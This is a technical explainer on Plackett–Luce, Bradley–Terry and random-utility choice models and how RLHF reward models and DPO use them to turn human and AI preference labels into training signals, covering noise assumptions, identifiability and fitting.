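# Plackett–Luce and random-utility models of human preference data: how they model a rater's choice and what they assume about noise

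## How raters' choices become training data

Plackett–Luce and random-utility models give the probability that a person will pick a particular option from several, or rank them all in a particular order. A random-utility model assumes that each option has some value to the chooser, called its utility, and that a random disturbance shifts this value each time the person chooses. The person picks the option with the highest shifted value. The Plackett–Luce rule is the formula that follows when the disturbance has one specific distribution. With two options, it is called the Bradley–Terry model. Psychologists, statisticians and economists developed these models between the 1920s and the 1970s.

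AI developers now use the same formulas to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, whom many papers call annotators or labelers, compare two or more answers to the same prompt. From their choices, developers estimate a reward for each answer, a number for how good it is, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the procedure into three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preference data, and optimize the language model against that reward model. The choice model is used in the second step to convert raters' choices into rewards, so any error in how it represents people carries over into the third step.

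### From a prompt to a choice

In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert shows two replies to the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish", one from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asks which is better. A person has to read both poems and choose, because no program can check the answer as it could for a sum or a piece of code.

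The model that writes the poems has already been trained in two stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text taught it to continue a passage, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitated answers that people wrote, taught it to reply to a request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to 33,000. The last step used another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels.

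A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the developer can give it the goldfish prompt four times and get four different poems, A, B, C and D. The answers a rater sees together are called the displayed set.

Raters respond in one of three formats. In a pair, the rater chooses the better of two answers. In a pick, the rater chooses the best of several answers, here four labeled A to D. In a ranking, the rater puts all four in order. A ranking records the most, with 24 possible outcomes, compared with four for a pick and two for a pair. A rater who picks C has put it above the other three but has not ordered A, B and D, whereas a ranking orders all six pairs. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures at once, so they collect picks during ordinary use. Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, collects pairs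 and lets visitors declare a tie. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings, and Lambert puts the number of answers per prompt at four to nine.

Some interfaces collect more than this. Anthropic's early raters marked on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was, and raters on other projects score each answer on its own from 1 to 5. Most of that detail never reaches the reward model. According to Lambert's lecture, almost everyone trains on pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer, and Anthropic reduced its eight-point ratings to the same form. The record is therefore the same whether a rater found C slightly better than A or far better.

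### Why a choice needs a probability model

Suppose ten raters compare poems A and B, and seven choose A. The developer wants to give each poem one reward. If every rater had to choose the poem with the higher reward, no pair of rewards would fit the data, because three raters chose B. The same problem arises when one person chooses A on Monday and B on Thursday. Raters also make mistakes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained game-playing and robot-control programs on human comparisons. They built a 10% chance of a completely random response into their model, reasoning that raters keep making errors even when one option is plainly better.

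Even a perfectly consistent rater's choice shows which option they prefer but not by how much. "A is better than B" fits both rewards of 1 and 0 and rewards of 1,000 and 0. The developer could ask for scores instead, but Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily, and that the comparisons were equally useful for learning what people preferred.

A probability model deals with both difficulties. It lets a rater sometimes choose the lower-valued answer, and it ties how often this happens to how far apart the two answers are in value. A seven-to-three split then means a modest gap, and a 99-to-one split means a wide one. According to Koyejo's Stanford course slides, *Human Preference Models*, the main assumption of choice modeling is that the utility a person derives from one item over another is a function of how often the person chooses it in repeated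 choices. This is a strong assumption, because the model treats disagreement as a measure of the gap, whatever its cause. If the ten raters split because seven like rhyme and three can't stand it, the formula still returns a modest gap in a quality that all ten are assumed to perceive.

Lambert doubts that the single scale exists. He argues that preferences drift during labeling, depend on context and framing, can form cycles when the options are complex, and have many dimensions that the reward reduces to one. Random-utility models can treat some of this as noise, such as when a rater wavers between two poems they like about equally or occasionally contradicts an earlier ranking. The models are less suited to shifts in a consistent direction, such as a rater growing steadily stricter over a long session, because they assume that the noise is random and the underlying utility stays fixed.

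The Bradley–Terry model makes the link between reward and probability with the logistic function,

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. At z = 0 it gives 0.5, at z = 1 about 0.73, and at z = 3 about 0.95. Negative values mirror positive ones, so σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z). With r_A and r_B for the rewards of the two poems, the model reads

P(rater chooses A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B).

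The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 100 to both changes nothing, so the zero point is arbitrary. When a rater picks from a larger set, the Plackett–Luce rule gives each answer a probability of exp(its reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all the answers shown. With two answers, this reduces to the logistic formula. A ranking is then a series of picks: first the best of the four poems, then the best of the remaining three, and so on.

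Fitting the model means searching for the rewards under which the choices that raters really made were most probable. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product, which becomes vanishingly small with thousands of choices. Statisticians therefore take its logarithm, and the product becomes a sum. This sum is the log-likelihood. For the ten choices between A and B, with d standing for r_A − r_B, it is

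7 log σ(d) + 3 log σ(−d).

At d = 0, where the poems count as equally good, the sum is −6.93. At d = 3 it falls to −9.49, because the model then gives each of the three dissenting choices a probability of less than 5%, so each adds about −3.05 to the sum. The sum reaches its maximum of −6.11 at d = log(7/3), or about 0.85, where the predicted share of raters who choose A is exactly 70%.

A working reward model is a language model with a small extra layer. It takes in a prompt and an answer and computes one number, rather than storing a separate number for each poem. Fitting adjusts its weights to raise the log-likelihood of all the choices in the dataset, across thousands of prompts and many raters. The fitted model can then score a poem that no rater has read, which is why developers build one. Christiano and colleagues point out that direct human feedback at every step would be prohibitively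 expensive for a system that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

### Training against the reward

In the last step the language model writes a new goldfish poem, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that high-scoring poems become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The scores are only estimates, though, and a language model that chases them hard enough will end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Developers guard against this with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, the reference model. What they maximize is

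average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The best possible solution has a known form. It gives each answer y to a prompt x the probability

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

in which π_ref is the reference model and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one.

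The formula uses the size of the gap between two responses, so knowing only their order would not have been enough. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, and the fitted gap is 0.85, as above. With β = 1, the ideal trained model would write A and B in a ratio of seven to three, the same split as the raters. With β = 0.1, the ratio would be (7/3) to the tenth power, or about 4,800 to one, so the model would almost never write B, although three in ten raters preferred it. The gap, which comes from the choice model, and β together determine how much of a minority preference remains after training.

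Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2023, reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The derivation, which Lambert goes through, solves the formula above for the reward. If the trained model is the best solution for some reward, that reward must equal β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). Subtracting the reward of B from the reward of A cancels the Z(x) term, which depends only on the prompt, and the Bradley–Terry probability becomes σ(β log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x))). The language models supply every probability in this expression, so the developer can raise the log-likelihood of the raters' choices by adjusting the language model directly, without sampling new answers or using reinforcement learning. DPO still assumes the Bradley–Terry choice model, so it shares any flaws in that model's description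 of raters. The DPO paper also contains a Plackett–Luce version for rankings, which Lambert describes as far less common in practice.

### Where the models came from

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927 that a person who compares two things has a fluctuating impression of each and reports whichever is stronger, which is a random-utility model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model for pairs in 1952, although the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied the same formula in the 1920s to rate players in tournaments. In *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), the psychologist R. Duncan Luce set out the rule for picks from sets of any size. The economist Daniel McFadden connected Luce's rule to utility maximization in 1974. As Koyejo recounts, McFadden used such models to predict demand for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid-transit system before it was built, and he won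 a Nobel prize in 2000 for his theory of discrete choice. Robin Plackett's 1975 paper on permutations covered rankings. Christiano and colleagues brought this work into deep reinforcement learning in 2017, citing both Bradley and Terry and Luce. Their contractors compared video clips one or two seconds long, and about an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues applied the approach to a general-purpose language model, and their raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

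### Preference data in 2026

Developers no longer rely on RLHF alone in the last stages of training. For mathematics and code, they increasingly reward answers that a program can verify, and they use preference data mainly for qualities that no program can check, such as tone, clarity and style. Lambert describes how a developer buys such data from a specialist firm: a small contract costs about $500,000, the data arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer often throws out much of the early material while the two sides are still settling the instructions. Developers also collect choices from their products' users by showing them two answers side by side. Outsiders can inspect very little of this. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

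A growing share of the labels comes from AI models rather than people. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more and one from a strong AI model less than a cent. In Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model receives a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and selects the answer that fits the principle better. Developers usually fit these labels with the same models they use for human ones, through a Bradley–Terry reward model or DPO. These models describe AI labels less well than they appear to. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while AI labels have low noise and high bias. A random-utility model has a term for noise but none for a bias that every label shares, so a judge that always favors the longer answer produces the same data as a population of raters who value length. Developers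 also often set the judge's sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the variation between repeated judgments that the noise term normally represents. For two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers skipped the comparison. They took the chosen answers from a large model and the rejected answers from a much smaller one in the same family, then trained on the pairs with DPO as if someone had chosen between them.

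## From noisy utility to the Plackett–Luce rule

Suppose a rater reads three answers to one prompt, A, B and C, with utilities u_A, u_B and u_C. The rater picks the answer with the largest noisy utility:

U_A = u_A + ε_A, U_B = u_B + ε_B, U_C = u_C + ε_C

The noise terms ε are independent and identically distributed, so they all come from the same distribution and none carries information about the others.

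Louis Thurstone arrived at this picture after noticing that his subjects' judgments were inconsistent. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), he noted that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions gives different verdicts. He called the fluctuating impression behind each verdict the discriminal process. He left open whether this process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical, because his law did not depend on the answer.

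The probability that the rater picks A depends on the distribution of the noise. For most distributions, finding this probability requires computing an integral numerically. With Gumbel noise, the integral has a simple solution, which is the Plackett–Luce rule.

### Gumbel noise as a race between clocks

A Gumbel noise term falls below t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). The distribution has a single peak and a longer right tail, with a mean of about 0.58 and a standard deviation of about 1.28. Psychologists have called it the double exponential distribution, and economists call it the extreme value distribution.

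The shortest derivation uses waiting times. The psychologists Holman and Marley found the result, and *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives the proof. If an alarm clock rings at rate w and is equally likely to ring at every moment, however long it has been silent, the probability that it is still silent after time t is exp(−wt). A higher rate means a shorter wait on average.

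Let T be the waiting time of a clock with rate 1. The number −log T is at most t exactly when T is at least exp(−t), which happens with probability exp(−exp(−t)). So −log T has the Gumbel distribution, and it can stand in for the noise:

U_A = u_A − log T_A = −log(T_A / w_A), where w_A = exp(u_A).

The answer with the largest U is therefore the one with the smallest T/w. Dividing a rate-1 waiting time by w gives the waiting time of a clock with rate w. The choice is then equivalent to a race in which each answer has a clock whose rate is its weight, exp(utility), and the rater picks the answer whose clock rings first.

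To find A's chance of winning, take a short interval dt around time t. A's clock rings in that interval with probability w_A exp(−w_A t) dt, and the clocks of B and C are both still silent with probability exp(−w_B t) × exp(−w_C t). Multiplying these and adding up over all times gives

P(A first) = ∫ w_A exp(−(w_A + w_B + w_C)t) dt = w_A / (w_A + w_B + w_C).

This is the Plackett–Luce rule for picking one answer. Each additional answer adds a term to the sum. With two answers, A and B, dividing top and bottom by w_A gives 1/(1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))), the logistic formula of the Bradley–Terry model.

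Let the weights of A, B and C be 5, 3 and 2, which correspond to rewards of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. The rater picks A with probability 5/10, B with probability 3/10 and C with probability 2/10.

Two sets of course notes, the University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) and a derivation from EPFL, reach the same formula by treating A's rivals as a single answer. The largest of several utilities with Gumbel noise is also a utility with Gumbel noise, and its weight is the sum of their weights. B and C together are therefore equivalent to one answer of weight 5, the same weight as A, so A wins half the time.

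### Rankings as repeated picks

Rankings need no new assumption, because one draw of the noise puts all three answers in the order in which their clocks ring. If A's clock rings first, at time s, the probability that B's clock stays silent for a further time t is exp(−w_B(s + t)) / exp(−w_B s) = exp(−w_B t), the same as at the start. The same holds for C, with its own weight, so B's clock rings before C's with probability 3/(3 + 2) = 0.6. The order A, B, C therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

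For any number of answers, the probability of a ranking is a product with one factor per place. Each factor is the weight of the answer in that place divided by the total weight of that answer and all those ranked below it. The six possible rankings of A, B and C have the following probabilities.

| Ranking | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 5/10 × 3/5 | 0.300 |
| A, C, B | 5/10 × 2/5 | 0.200 |
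| B, A, C | 3/10 × 5/7 | 0.214 |
| B, C, A | 3/10 × 2/7 | 0.086 |
| C, A, B | 2/10 × 5/8 | 0.125 |
| C, B, A | 2/10 × 3/8 | 0.075 |

A ranks above B in three of the rankings: A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Their probabilities sum to 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.625, or 5/8, which is the probability the Bradley–Terry model gives for choosing A when the rater sees only A and B. The two models also agree on the other pairs, where A ranks above C with probability 5/7 and B ranks above C with probability 3/5. In this model, pairwise choices, single picks and rankings can all be used to estimate the same three weights.

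The probabilities do depend, though, on whether the rater picks the best answer first or the worst. In the table, where the best is picked first, C comes last with probability 0.300 + 0.214 = 0.514. If the rater instead looks for the worst answer and follows the same rule with the weights inverted to 1/5, 1/3 and 1/2, C is picked as the worst with probability 15/31, or 0.484. Luce proved in 1959 that the two descriptions cannot both hold unless all the answers are equally good. Yellott traces the conflict to the asymmetry of Gumbel noise. Picking the smallest U is the same as picking the largest −U, and a Gumbel distribution with its sign changed is no longer Gumbel. He also offers a repair, in which the rater who looks for the worst answer reverses the utilities but not the noise. The algebra then works in both directions, but the repair assumes that an answer makes a different kind of impression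 on a rater who is looking for faults.

### Normal noise

Thurstone himself assumed normal noise, the familiar bell curve. In the simplest version of his theory, which he called Case V, every impression fluctuates by the same amount, with standard deviation σ. If the fluctuations are independent, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

Φ((u_A − u_B) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Economists call this the probit model. Thurstone held his choice loosely and suggested that researchers might try triangular and other distributions. Had he tried the Gumbel, he would in effect have discovered Luce's rule three decades early, as Yellott remarks, but the distribution became prominent in statistics only from 1928.

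For pairs, Bradley–Terry and normal noise give nearly the same predictions. Suppose raters prefer A to B 62.5% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply, 5/3 × 3/2 = 5/2, which predicts that raters prefer A to C 71.4% of the time. Under normal noise the z-scores add, 0.319 + 0.253 = 0.572, which predicts 71.6%. Raters would have to compare A with C nearly 50,000 times before the sampling error shrank to the size of that gap. The difference is clearer on lopsided pairs. If A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time, C should beat A once in 362 comparisons under Bradley–Terry and about once in 2,000 under normal noise.

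A model with a quite different mechanism can make similar predictions for pairs. The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1969 that each option has a threshold and that the chooser's excitation varies. If the excitation passes only one threshold, the chooser takes that option; if both, the chooser picks at random; if neither, the chooser tries again. This model predicts that A is chosen over C 70% of the time. According to Yellott, all three models fit the large body of pair data in Dawkins's paper very well.

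Three answers at once are more revealing. Take Gumbel noise and flip its sign, so that the long tail lies on the left. No pair probability changes, because a pair depends only on the difference between two noise terms, and that difference has the same distribution after the flip. The picks from all three answers do change:

| Noise | A over B | B over C | A over C | Picks of A, B, C from all three |
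|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 62.5% | 60% | 71.4% | 50.0%, 30.0%, 20.0% |
| Normal | 62.5% | 60% | 71.6% | 51.7%, 29.9%, 18.4% |
| Gumbel with its sign flipped | 62.5% | 60% | 71.4% | 53.3%, 29.8%, 17.0% |

When the noise has a long right tail, a weak answer sometimes gets a large boost and beats both rivals. The best answer wins more often when the long tail is on the left, because large shocks then only lower an answer's utility. Reducing the sampling error to the size of the gap between 50.0% and 51.7% would take about 850 picks, far fewer than the comparisons needed for the A–C pair.

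In a 1977 paper, Yellott worked out which noise distributions produce Luce's rule when the noise is independent and identically distributed and the probability of preferring one option to another rises smoothly with the gap in utility. For pairs, a model agrees with Luce's rule whenever the difference between two noise terms follows a logistic distribution. Gumbel noise has this property, but so do other distributions, including the flipped Gumbel and one that the statistician R. G. Laha constructed in 1964. The formula for Laha's distribution takes up at least a page, and Yellott admits that no one would want to use it as a theory of choice. Once an experiment includes sets of three as well as pairs, only Gumbel noise agrees with Luce's rule. Pairs alone are enough to identify normal noise, because a theorem by the mathematician Harald Cramér implies that if the differences are normal, the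 noise itself must be normal.

Yellott conjectured that choices from sets of three would determine the type of noise for every model in his class. He gave a counterexample in a later note, but the theorem about Gumbel noise still holds.

Developers who train on pairs can check whether the logistic curve fits, but even with unlimited pairs they could not determine whether the noise is Gumbel. This doesn't matter if they use the fitted rewards only to predict other pairs. If they use them to predict which of three poems a user will pick, they rely on an assumption in the table that their data never tested.

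### Luce's axiom

Luce derived the rule without mentioning noise. He started from a condition on choices, now usually called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the odds of picking A over B don't depend on which other answers are shown. If raters pick A and B in the ratio 5 to 3 when they see only those two, the ratio must still be 5 to 3 when they also see C.

The formula follows from the axiom, provided no probability is exactly zero. Suppose C has a weight of 1. A's weight is then the odds of A against C, here 5/2, and B's weight is the odds of B against C, here 3/2. By the axiom, these odds are the same in every displayed set, so when all three options are displayed, their probabilities are in the ratio 5/2 to 3/2 to 1. The probabilities must sum to one, so they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The same argument works for sets of any size. Conversely, probabilities proportional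 to fixed weights always satisfy the axiom. Only the ratios of the weights matter, so 5, 3 and 2 give the same probabilities as 5/2, 3/2 and 1.

According to *Logit*, a chapter of Train's (2012) textbook on discrete choice, this was the original derivation of the formula, and the economist Jacob Marschak showed in 1960 that Luce's axioms are consistent with utility maximization. A clear advantage of Luce's approach is that his axiom concerns only frequencies that an experimenter can count, whereas nobody can observe a Gumbel draw in a rater's head. Yellott calls the inner process "redundant excess baggage" for anyone who already accepts the axiom. But if adding C changes the odds between A and B, as experimenters have often found, then the axiom is wrong, and so is the assumption of independent Gumbel noise around fixed utilities.

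The axiom implies that each option has a weight but leaves open how that weight depends on utility. Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, gives conditions that determine this. One is that adding the same amount to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. The ratio of two weights can then depend only on the difference in utility, and a smooth weight function with that property has to be exponential. He also requires that the options' labels make no difference and that changing the utility of a third option does not affect the odds between the other two. After reviewing the evidence, he finds that typical experiments seem to violate the last two conditions.

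The classical proofs assume that the experimenter has choice probabilities for every possible set of options, or at least for every pair. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that real data typically contain neither. They work out what the rule requires of whatever sets are available, even when some options are never chosen. Preference data for language models are an extreme case of incomplete data, since many prompts come with a single displayed set.

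Yellott connects the two routes with a condition weaker than Luce's. If someone choosing among a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk is instead offered several identical copies of each, with the same number of each drink, it seems fair to expect the chance of choosing coffee to stay the same. Yellott proves that, among models with independent, identically distributed noise, only those with Gumbel noise guarantee this. For example, two copies each of A, B and C have total weights of 10, 6 and 4, so the shares remain 50%, 30% and 20%. If the noise had a firm upper limit, adding copies would make the best answer increasingly certain to win. With enough copies, at least one copy of each answer would receive noise close to the limit, so the difference in utilities would determine the winner.

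### The assumptions, one by one

In applied work, the derivation comes down to a few conditions on the noise. Bierlaire's lecture slides, *Choice with multiple alternatives*, state that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed across both options and people, with one common scale. For raters who compare a language model's answers, this means that the noise in a rater's judgment of one answer is independent of the noise in every other judgment, and that its spread is the same for all answers and all raters.

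A standard reward model has no input for the rater's identity, so it assumes that all raters share one utility for each answer. Koyejo notes that most machine-learning applications pool people in this way, but warns that individual differences may matter.

The model assumes that the noise on each answer is independent of the noise on the others. Noise that all the answers share doesn't change any comparison, as when a rater in a generous mood thinks better of A, B and C alike. Yellott shows that no choice experiment could detect such a shared term, so his theorem about Gumbel noise holds only if one assumes independence from the start. Noise that only some answers share is a problem because it can change comparisons. If A and B rhyme and C does not, a rater in the mood for rhyme will think better of both A and B, but not of C. Koyejo's slides suggest using a joint distribution for the noise,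 which allows the noise on related answers to be correlated but gives up the simple formula.

The model assumes that the noise has the same spread for every prompt and every rater. Judgments are taken to be as noisy for a joke request as for a question about tax law, and as noisy from a careful rater as from one rushing to finish a batch. Anyone who has done this kind of work is unlikely to believe this. Some models give each rater a separate noise level, but the standard loss function includes no such term.

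Finally, the rater always chooses exactly one answer. Ties have probability zero because the noise varies continuously, and the rater cannot skip a comparison or reject all the answers. A website that lets visitors declare a tie has to drop those votes or extend the model. Every answer also has some chance of winning, and even with a reward gap of 10, the worse of two answers wins about once in 22,000 comparisons.

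### The constant and the scale

Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Rewards are identified only in part.

As in the two-answer case, adding a constant to every reward does not change any choice probability. Raters compare answers only within a prompt, so this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. So if a poem gets a reward of 4 and a recipe written for a different prompt gets 2, the poem is not necessarily the better answer. The overall level of a neural reward model's rewards for each prompt comes from its architecture and starting weights, not from the raters' comparisons.

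The constant is harmless in the training step because it is absorbed into the factor Z(x), but it matters to a developer who wants to keep only answers that score above some threshold. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) criticizes Bradley–Terry rewards for this, and its proposed remedy also requires labels that grade answers as good, normal or bad.

Choices also cannot identify the scale of the utilities. If all the utilities and all the noise are doubled, the same answer comes out on top every time. Utilities of 3.22, 2.20 and 1.39 with doubled noise therefore give the same 50%, 30% and 20% as 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69 with ordinary noise. Choices determine only the ratio of utility to noise, so modelers settle the scale by fixing the noise at its standard size. In *Derivation of the logit model*, Bierlaire warns that the scale still exists even though the data cannot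 identify it, and that this matters when someone applies the model in a particular setting.

If a group of raters had the original utilities but twice the noise, their weights would shrink to the square roots of 5, 3 and 2, and they would pick A only 41.5% of the time. With half the noise, the weights would be 25, 9 and 4, and they would pick A 65.8% of the time. A developer who fits the standard model to the noisier group will find reward gaps half as large and wrongly conclude that the answers are closer in quality. With equal starting probabilities and β = 1, the ideal model trained on these rewards would write A and B in a ratio of 1.29 to one instead of 1.67 to one, only because the raters were less careful.

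Any transformation that preserves the order of the noisy utilities leaves every choice unchanged. For example, a model in which A is worth 0.51 more than B and noise is added fits the data as well as one in which A is worth 5/3 as much as B and noise multiplies the utilities. We therefore cannot tell from choices alone whether A is better by some amount or by some factor.

### Whose noise is it?

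Thurstone began with one person whose impressions fluctuate. In *Rank Order as a Psychophysical Method* (1931), he considers two specimens shown either repeatedly to one subject or once to each subject in a group. In both cases he expects a slight majority for the slightly better specimen. He uses the same formula for how one subject's judgments vary over repeated showings and for how judgments vary across a group.

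Suppose 62.5% of the choices favor A over B. Every rater might waver, with a 62.5% chance of choosing A on any given occasion. Or 62.5% of raters might firmly prefer A while the rest firmly prefer B. In that second case, the table of six rankings shows the share of raters who hold each order, with 30% holding A, B, C, 20% holding A, C, B, and so on. If each rater answers once, the two populations produce identical data. Asking the same people again would distinguish the two populations, because waverers would repeat their first choice only 53% of the time, while people with fixed preferences would always repeat it.

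Economists often use the noise term to represent variation between people. It covers whatever the analyst failed to measure, including tastes that the chooser knows well. Lecture slides from EPFL motivate the extreme value distribution by treating each noise term as the maximum of many such unobserved attributes. Some recent work on language models also starts from variation between people. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, first give every user a fixed ranking of the answers, then extend their results to populations of several types, each with its own Plackett–Luce rewards, a structure that economists call a mixed logit. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single reward with a distribution of quality scores for each answer, which can have two peaks when raters fall into two camps. The paper presents the Bradley–Terry model as the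 special case in which this distribution is a Gumbel of fixed shape, which has only one peak.

If the noise is one person's wavering, the utility describes that person, and asking them repeatedly would measure it more and more precisely. If it is instead variation between people, the utility is the center of a range of opinions, and possibly nobody holds that central opinion. Independent noise is also less plausible in that case. A momentary lapse of attention to one poem need not affect the judgment of the next, but someone who likes A for its rhymes will probably also like B if B rhymes, and will still like both tomorrow.

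## Fitting a reward model to pairs, picks and rankings

Developers fit the model by maximizing the log-likelihood, whether the noise comes from one rater's inconsistency or from differences between raters. Each choice adds one term to the log-likelihood, and the form of that term depends on the feedback format.

If a rater chose A over B in a pair, the term is

log σ(r_A − r_B).

If a rater picked A from A, B and C, it is

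r_A − log(exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C)).

If a rater ranked the three answers A, B, C, it is

[r_A − log(exp(r_A) + exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))] + [r_B − log(exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))].

Since a ranking is a series of picks, a ranking of K answers has K − 1 such brackets.

Khetan and Oh (2016) point out in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* that the log-likelihood has a single peak in all three formats when every answer has its own free reward. An optimizer that keeps increasing the log-likelihood will therefore reach the best fit. This is not guaranteed for a neural reward model, because its rewards are a nonlinear function of its weights.

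### Updates in proportion to surprise

Training increases the log-likelihood in small steps along its gradient. For a pair, the log-likelihood is log σ(d), where d is the chosen item's reward minus the other's. Its derivative with respect to d is 1 − σ(d), the probability the model gave to the item the rater did not choose. Suppose the model gave A a 90% chance of beating B. If the rater chooses A, the step raises r_A and lowers r_B by 0.1 times the step size. If the rater chooses B, the step lowers r_A and raises r_B by 0.9 times the step size, so the less expected choice moves the rewards nine times as far.

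Training on a pick pushes the chosen answer's reward up by one minus its predicted probability, and pushes every other answer's reward down by its predicted probability. For a ranking, the pushes from the successive picks add up. If a reward model scores A, B and C equally and a rater ranks them A, B, C, the pick of A pushes A up by 2/3 and B and C down by 1/3 each. The choice of B over C then pushes B up by 1/2 and C down by 1/2. The total is +2/3 for A, +1/6 for B and −5/6 for C.

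These pushes change the reward model's weights, so a choice between two poems also changes the scores of many other texts. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies a simplified case in which the language model turns each prompt and answer into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each pair then moves the weights along the difference between the two answers' features.

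The fit settles when the pushes from the raters' choices cancel. In the earlier example of seven raters for A and three for B, this happens at a predicted share of 70%, where seven pushes of 0.3 balance three of 0.7. But if only one rater compares A and B and picks A, there is no opposing push. The term log σ(r_A − r_B) keeps rising as the gap widens, so the best fit for that pair alone is an infinite gap. Much preference data has only one label per pair. The rewards stay finite because other choices affect the same weights and because developers stop training early. Zhu and colleagues limit the size of the weights.

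The shared weights also connect the prompts. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that a global ranking requires a connected network of comparisons. Statisticians cannot place two groups of tennis players on one scale if no member of one group has played a member of the other. Preference data consists of thousands of such separate groups, one for each prompt, linked only by the shared weights.

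### Plackett–Luce DPO

DPO's substitution of log-probability ratios for rewards works for rankings as it does for pairs. The Z(x) term cancels again, and A's weight in the Plackett–Luce rule becomes

v_A = (π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x))^β.

The probability of the ranking A, B, C is then

v_A/(v_A + v_B + v_C) × v_B/(v_B + v_C).

At the start of training, the model is identical to its reference, so every v equals 1 and all six rankings are equally likely. The pushes for the ranking A, B, C are therefore again 2/3, 1/6 and −5/6, but now they are multiplied by β and act on the log-probabilities of the three answers.

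The likelihood depends only on the ratios between the items' weights. If the rater prefers A to B, training can therefore make both less probable, as long as B's probability falls by a larger factor.

### Splitting rankings into pairs

InstructGPT's raters ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into all its pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry model to those, instead of fitting the ranking formula to the whole ranking. K answers contain K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The researchers divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs so that a prompt with nine answers would not count six times as much as one with four.

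"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data when pairs from all prompts were shuffled together. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so training on shuffled pairs could update the model on the same answer up to eight times. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch, where they contribute to a single update, stopped the overfitting and improved predictions on held-out comparisons. It also saved computation, because the model scored each of the nine answers once instead of producing 72 scores for 36 separate pairs.

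Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett–Luce Model*, trace splitting to a 2013 paper by Azari Soufiani and colleagues, who called it breaking. Statisticians ask whether such a shortcut is consistent, meaning that its estimates approach the true rewards as the data grow without limit.

Splitting complete rankings into pairs gives consistent reward estimates if raters follow the Plackett–Luce rule. Under that rule, A ranks above B as often as A would beat B in a separate comparison, so the gradient from each pair averages to zero at the true rewards. A pick can also be split into pairs, with the winner against each loser. When either A or B is picked, the odds between them are the same as if only those two had been offered, because the rule assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

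Keeping only some of the pairs from a ranking can cause problems. Khetan and Oh report a condition for avoiding them, which Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved. If a developer pairs an answer with one ranked below it, they must also pair it with every other answer ranked below it and give all those pairs equal weight. Keeping only the best and worst answers, a natural way to get one chosen and one rejected answer for DPO, breaks this condition when a ranking has three or more answers.

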